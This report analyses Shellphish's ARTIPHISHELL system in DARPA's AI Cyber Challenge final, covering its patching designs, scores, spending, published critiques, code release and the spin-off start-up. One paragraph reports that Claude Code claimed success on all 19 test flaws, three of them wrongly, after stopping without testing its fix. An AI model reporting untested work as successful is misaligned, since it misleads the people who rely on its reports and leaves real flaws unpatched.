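Shellphish put a lot of work into its patchers, which raises the question of whether an off-the-shelf coding agent would have done as well. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC delta scans. The study did not test ARTIPHISHELL, but ARTIPHISHELL's one-shot patcher resembles the study's fixed workflow, and its agentic patcher resembles the multi-agent design.

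The fixed workflow follows the same steps every time: analyze the code, ask a model for a patch, test it and try again with the error messages. The single agent chooses its own steps, using a set of tools made for patching. The multi-agent system divides the work among agents that specialize in tasks such as root cause analysis, patch writing and testing. The fourth design is Claude Code, a general coding agent with no special patching tools. All four received a working proof, the code change that introduced the flaw and the project's tests.

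| Design | Flaws patched with GPT-5 | Flaws patched with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 |

Claude Code did best, although it used far more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). Token costs would hardly have mattered to Shellphish, which left most of its model budget unspent. The multi-agent result is less encouraging for ARTIPHISHELL's design, since the same specialized agents produced 13 patches with one model and 8 with another. Xu and colleagues found that the multi-agent system needed only a few model calls on easy flaws but often repeated steps without making progress on hard ones.

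Claude Code also reported success on all 19 flaws, including the three it got wrong. One of the three was in the coordination software ZooKeeper, in a function that counts the colons in a server address. The function restarts its search from the beginning each time, so it keeps finding the same colon and never finishes. Claude Code stopped after a first fix without testing it against every proof, while the multi-agent system with GPT-5 repaired the loop. An agent like this would still need checks like ARTIPHISHELL's.

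The sample is small, so a lead of three flaws could be partly luck. Xu and colleagues also counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, which is a less strict test than human review. Team Atlanta reviewed its patches by hand. Its best set-up in early 2026 correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model, but about a fifth of the patches that passed its automatic checks were still wrong. Results depended more on the model than on the agent software, which suggests that better models would have helped Shellphish more than a more elaborate patcher.

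Wang and colleagues' results are more favorable to specialized patchers. With both systems using GPT-5.2, Kumushi patched 152 of the 178 flaws and Codex patched 153, according to automatic checks. Reviewers then compared their patches for 144 flaws without knowing which system had written them. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the rest as ties. This suggests that careful root cause analysis leads to better patches even when tests don't detect the difference.

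However, Kumushi had the advantage of a prompt with guidelines for writing good fixes, which Codex did not get, and this may explain some of the difference. Kumushi also had up to 12 hours of fuzzing per flaw to collect evidence before writing a patch, twice the length of a delta scan. It cost about $4 per flaw, against less than $1 for Codex.

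## The August 2025 final and the public release

The scored round of the final lasted about 143 hours, during which the seven teams could not intervene in their systems. The organizers released 53 tasks in seven phases. According to Zhang and colleagues, five did not count because they came without harnesses. The other 48 contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Eight of the 48 had no planted flaws and only gave the systems a chance to find real ones. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

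ARTIPHISHELL came fifth with 135.9 points, about a third of the winner's score. Only the top three teams won prizes, of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Total score | Cloud spending | Model spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
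| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 |

### Where the points went

ARTIPHISHELL finished 83.5 points behind Trail of Bits, mostly because it scored lower on patches and bundles. Each team had 31 counted proofs of flaws, 28 of them accurate, and ARTIPHISHELL earned only 4.6 points less for them. It had 11 accurate patches to Trail of Bits' 19 and scored 46.6 points less in that category. It also scored 39.8 points less on bundles, most of which need a patch, but 7.5 points more on SARIF reports, where nine of its 13 verdicts were right.

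Holding patches for an hour accounts for little of this. The delay lost ARTIPHISHELL at most half a point per patch and a quarter of a point per bundle, or about 7 points in all, and the system finished 17.8 points behind fourth place. It probably lost more points from missing bundles. ARTIPHISHELL had 11 correct patches but only seven bundles, and four more bundles at its average of 3.6 points would have added about 14. Every ARTIPHISHELL patch starts from a proof, so it is odd that four were never bundled, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

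ARTIPHISHELL was also slow. Most systems submitted most of their work during the first quarter of a task, while ARTIPHISHELL's submissions were spread over the whole window. Its average proof earned 1.71 of a possible 2 points. Under the time-decay formula, that score corresponds to a submission about 29 percent of the way through the task, compared with about 13 percent for Trail of Bits.

The team's caution earned it few points. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, DARPA's program manager Andrew Carney showed a scoreboard on which 94.83 percent of ARTIPHISHELL's submissions were correct, the highest share of any team. Theori's share was 44 percent. It lost 16.3 points to accuracy penalties but still finished 75 points ahead of ARTIPHISHELL. Fewer than a quarter of All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain's counted patches were accurate, but the team still came fourth because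 it had 14 good ones. A looser filter would have helped ARTIPHISHELL only if the existing one was rejecting good patches, and the published figures don't show how many candidates it rejected.

ARTIPHISHELL was particularly weak in Java. It earned 16.5 points for Java proofs, fewer than any team except Lacrosse, which earned none. In C it earned 31.4 points for proofs, slightly more than Trail of Bits. This difference fits the system's design, since Shellphish had added a fuzzer for C but none for Java. Zhang and colleagues consider the Java scores a fairer comparison of ability than the C scores, because the organizers released all but one of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running.

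Trail of Bits spent seven times as much on models as Shellphish and a third as much on computing. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*, the university's security lab used more than 10 billion tokens of OpenAI's models during the two years of development. In the final, ARTIPHISHELL spent about $400 on OpenAI's models and $2,600 on Anthropic's. 42-b3yond-6ug spent even less on models and had the second-highest proof score, so a small model bill doesn't have to mean few proofs. But patching depends on models much more than fuzzing does. Some of ARTIPHISHELL's language-model components may have run less than the team intended, which would explain both the small bill and the small number of patches, but there is no direct evidence for this.

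### The configuration issue and the charge of over-engineering

Zhang and colleagues list a "configuration issue" at Shellphish among the critical bugs that kept the finalists from solving flaws within their reach, but they don't say what it was, when it began or which tasks it affected. They give more detail about other teams. Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for every Java task based on the document library Apache POI, and 42-b3yond-6ug, which published an open letter about the final, had a bug in the part that submitted patches.

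Shellphish does not seem to have published a similar account. Two of its members discussed the system at length in CTF Radiooo's *Shellphish's final AIxCC Submission with clasm and honululu* (2025), but the episode came out a month before the results. DARPA gave Shellphish an award for the best telemetry (the activity logs that each system sent to the organizers), so the relevant records may exist. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the telemetry from all the teams was incomplete and out of order, and usually isn't enough to determine why a system failed on a particular flaw.

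Zhang and colleagues judge that Shellphish "over-engineered at the expense of reliability" and missed flaws that basic techniques could handle. To measure what basic techniques can do, they ran a standard parallel fuzzer on the final's tasks, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, 30 in C and four in Java. They also ran Claude Code with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet model and gave it a working proof of each flaw. Human reviewers accepted its patches for 33 flaws. ARTIPHISHELL had 28 accurate proofs and 11 accurate patches. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only such basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

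The baseline had big advantages, as the paper acknowledges. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, with 16 processor cores each, and a flaw counted if any of three runs found it. A contest system had to divide its machines among as many as 55 harnesses without knowing which ones mattered. Claude Code also had three runs per flaw and never had to find a proof itself. The comparison shows that many of the flaws were fairly easy, but it doesn't show that a simple system would have found them all under contest conditions.

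One of ARTIPHISHELL's misses does support the criticism. The video decoder dav1d contained an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. The sanitizer most people use for memory errors doesn't report integer overflows, but another standard sanitizer does. Only Trail of Bits caught the flaw. Finding it required the second sanitizer, and ARTIPHISHELL's more advanced techniques didn't make up for not using it.

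It is less clear that the number of components was to blame. Team Atlanta's system was also large, with eight patching agents and several independent modules for finding bugs, and it won. Team Atlanta wrote that balancing innovation with stability was its greatest challenge. Trail of Bits and Theori had simpler systems, which stopped working after the third and fourth phases and still finished well ahead of ARTIPHISHELL. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Across the seven teams, larger systems were not consistently less reliable. ARTIPHISHELL clearly underperformed, but without knowing what the configuration issue was, it is hard to say whether a smaller system would have avoided it.

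Shellphish has apparently not replied publicly. The study by Zhang and colleagues, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, lists no author affiliation with any of Shellphish's three universities. The teams reviewed the relevant parts of the manuscript before submission, so Shellphish probably had a chance to object, though this doesn't mean it agreed.

### Eleven patches out of eleven

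Shellphish's best result was its patch accuracy. All 11 of its counted patches were accurate, and DARPA gave it the "The Doctor is In" award for a passing rate above 95 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the record to the strict filtering and to which tasks ARTIPHISHELL happened to patch. They caution against concluding that it had solved the problem of incorrect patches that pass every test.

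Their caution seems right, because 11 patches is a small sample. Team Atlanta's patches were accurate 83.8 percent of the time, and a system with that accuracy would get 11 in a row right about one time in seven. The contest's definition of accuracy was also lenient. It relied on automatic tests, and a patch that failed only the project's own tests would not have lowered a perfect accuracy score.

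The ACTION AI Institute, a federally funded research center that Vigna directs, goes much further, saying that ARTIPHISHELL's design ensured fixes that were "mathematically sound". ARTIPHISHELL's five patch checks justify calling the fixes well tested, but they don't support the institute's claim. For the badge program, they could show that 20 known files and a few minutes' worth of new ones no longer cause an overflow. A mathematical guarantee would require proof that no badge file can write past the 16-byte slot, and none of the five checks attempts that.

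### Figures for all seven teams together

Several figures from the final describe the finalists as a group, and some have changed since the award ceremony. Carney's slides reported that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77 percent, and the ACTION AI Institute repeats that percentage. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives a corrected total of 63 planted flaws, which means the systems found 86 percent of them and patched 43, or 68 percent. ARTIPHISHELL's 28 accurate proofs cover at most 44 percent of the planted flaws, and less if some of the proofs were for flaws that had not been planted.

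DARPA also reported that submitting a patch took an average of 45 minutes. ARTIPHISHELL must have been slower, since it held every patch for at least an hour. Its patches earned an average of 4.9 out of 6 points, which suggests they arrived between two and four hours into a task.

The ACTION AI Institute presents the $152 average as the cost of finding and patching a vulnerability, but Carney's slides define it as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a SARIF verdict or a bundle. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, so an average of $152 implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues, who leave out duplicates, count only about 430 accurate submissions, or one for every $830 spent. DARPA presumably included duplicates, such as Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs of one flaw. By Zhang and colleagues' count, ARTIPHISHELL's 55 accurate submissions cost about $1,050 each,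 and its total spending comes to more than $5,000 per accurate patch.

The count of real flaws found during the final has grown over time. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. According to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, the security company Ada Logics later checked the findings before anyone reported them to the projects' maintainers. It reproduced 27 issues, but not all of them were security problems. The Apache POI project, for example, warns users to expect any kind of exception when the software processes a document, so an input that only causes an exception doesn't count as a vulnerability there.

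DARPA says every team found at least one real flaw, so ARTIPHISHELL did too. Neither DARPA's announcement nor the study's list of the 25 flaws names the team behind each discovery. DARPA's awards for real flaws went to other teams. Team Atlanta won for finding the most, Theori for finding the most in Java, and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain for finding the first one in C.

### The code release

Shellphish was one of four teams that released their code on August 8, 2025, the day of the award ceremony. AIxCC links to the semifinal and final versions of ARTIPHISHELL on GitHub, along with the contest's scoring software and many of its tasks. DARPA promised that all seven systems would have a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the code.

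Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the released code of all seven systems in March 2026 and, in *OSS-CRS*, called the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Every team had built its own version of basic services, such as tracking what the models cost. The systems also depended on the contest's cloud environment, which no longer existed. The parts of each system were so tightly connected that a researcher couldn't take out one technique and use it elsewhere.

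All three problems apply to ARTIPHISHELL. It consists of 53 separately built container images (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run), connected by a message broker and two database systems. After the contest, Shellphish published a guide to running it locally, which Chin and colleagues count as partial support, while Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain released standalone versions of their systems. Someone who wanted only ARTIPHISHELL's grammar-based fuzzing would still have to rebuild that part from scratch. Mechanical Phish had been just as hard to install in 2016.

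Chin and colleagues have a stake in this argument because their paper presents a framework, also called OSS-CRS, as the solution. The framework gives every system a common interface and lets several of them run on one machine and share results. The only finalist's system they moved to it was Team Atlanta's, which came from their own university. It then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

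Nobody appears to have done the same for ARTIPHISHELL, and other finalists' systems have been much more visible since the contest. Woeste reports that the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain later found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million for fixing important software, and that they had found 83 vulnerabilities and received $830,000 by the time the program ended in March 2026. Neither article credits Shellphish with a particular discovery, but neither gives a full breakdown by team, so Shellphish may have contributed some of the 83.

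Shellphish members have since published AIJon, which writes annotations for fuzzers, and Kumushi, which writes patches. Both draw on ideas from ARTIPHISHELL. The clearest reuse of the system itself is by a company that ARTIPHISHELL's developers founded.

### The start-up

The company is also called Artiphishell. According to Artiphishell's *Built by Hackers*, all five founders come from Shellphish. Gibbs is chief executive. Arizona State University reports that the company has raised about $1.5 million and that Gibbs hoped to raise a larger round by the end of 2026.

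Companies already run scanners that produce thousands of warnings, and Artiphishell's *vTriage* describes a service that works out which of them are real rather than searching for new bugs. The service rebuilds the customer's software in a working environment and tries to produce an input that triggers the reported flaw. If it succeeds, it writes a patch, reruns the attack on the patched program and looks for ways around the fix. Artiphishell's *Product family* describes the patches as "human-gated", so a person presumably has to approve them, a step ARTIPHISHELL never required.

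This is close to the contest's SARIF task, in which ARTIPHISHELL relied on a language model's judgment alone. Artiphishell's *What Does Infosec Really Need from AI?* (2025) rejects just asking a model for a yes or no. The company says it combined its contest system with CVE-Genie, a research system that reproduces publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and tried the result on open bug reports for projects such as nginx and the image library libpng. It also worked with the developers of curl, which had closed its bug bounty program because AI-written reports of unconfirmed bugs had overwhelmed its reviewers.

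The evidence that the product works comes from the company. Gibbs says that in a test of 1,000 warnings, the system reproduced about 50 real vulnerabilities. That would save engineers a lot of time, and a reproduced flaw is much more convincing than a model's opinion. But the company gives low priority to warnings it can't reproduce, and Gibbs doesn't say how many of the other 950 were real. ARTIPHISHELL failed to prove more than half of the planted flaws in the final. Reproducing a flaw from a warning should be easier, because the warning identifies where to look, but some of the 950 were probably real.
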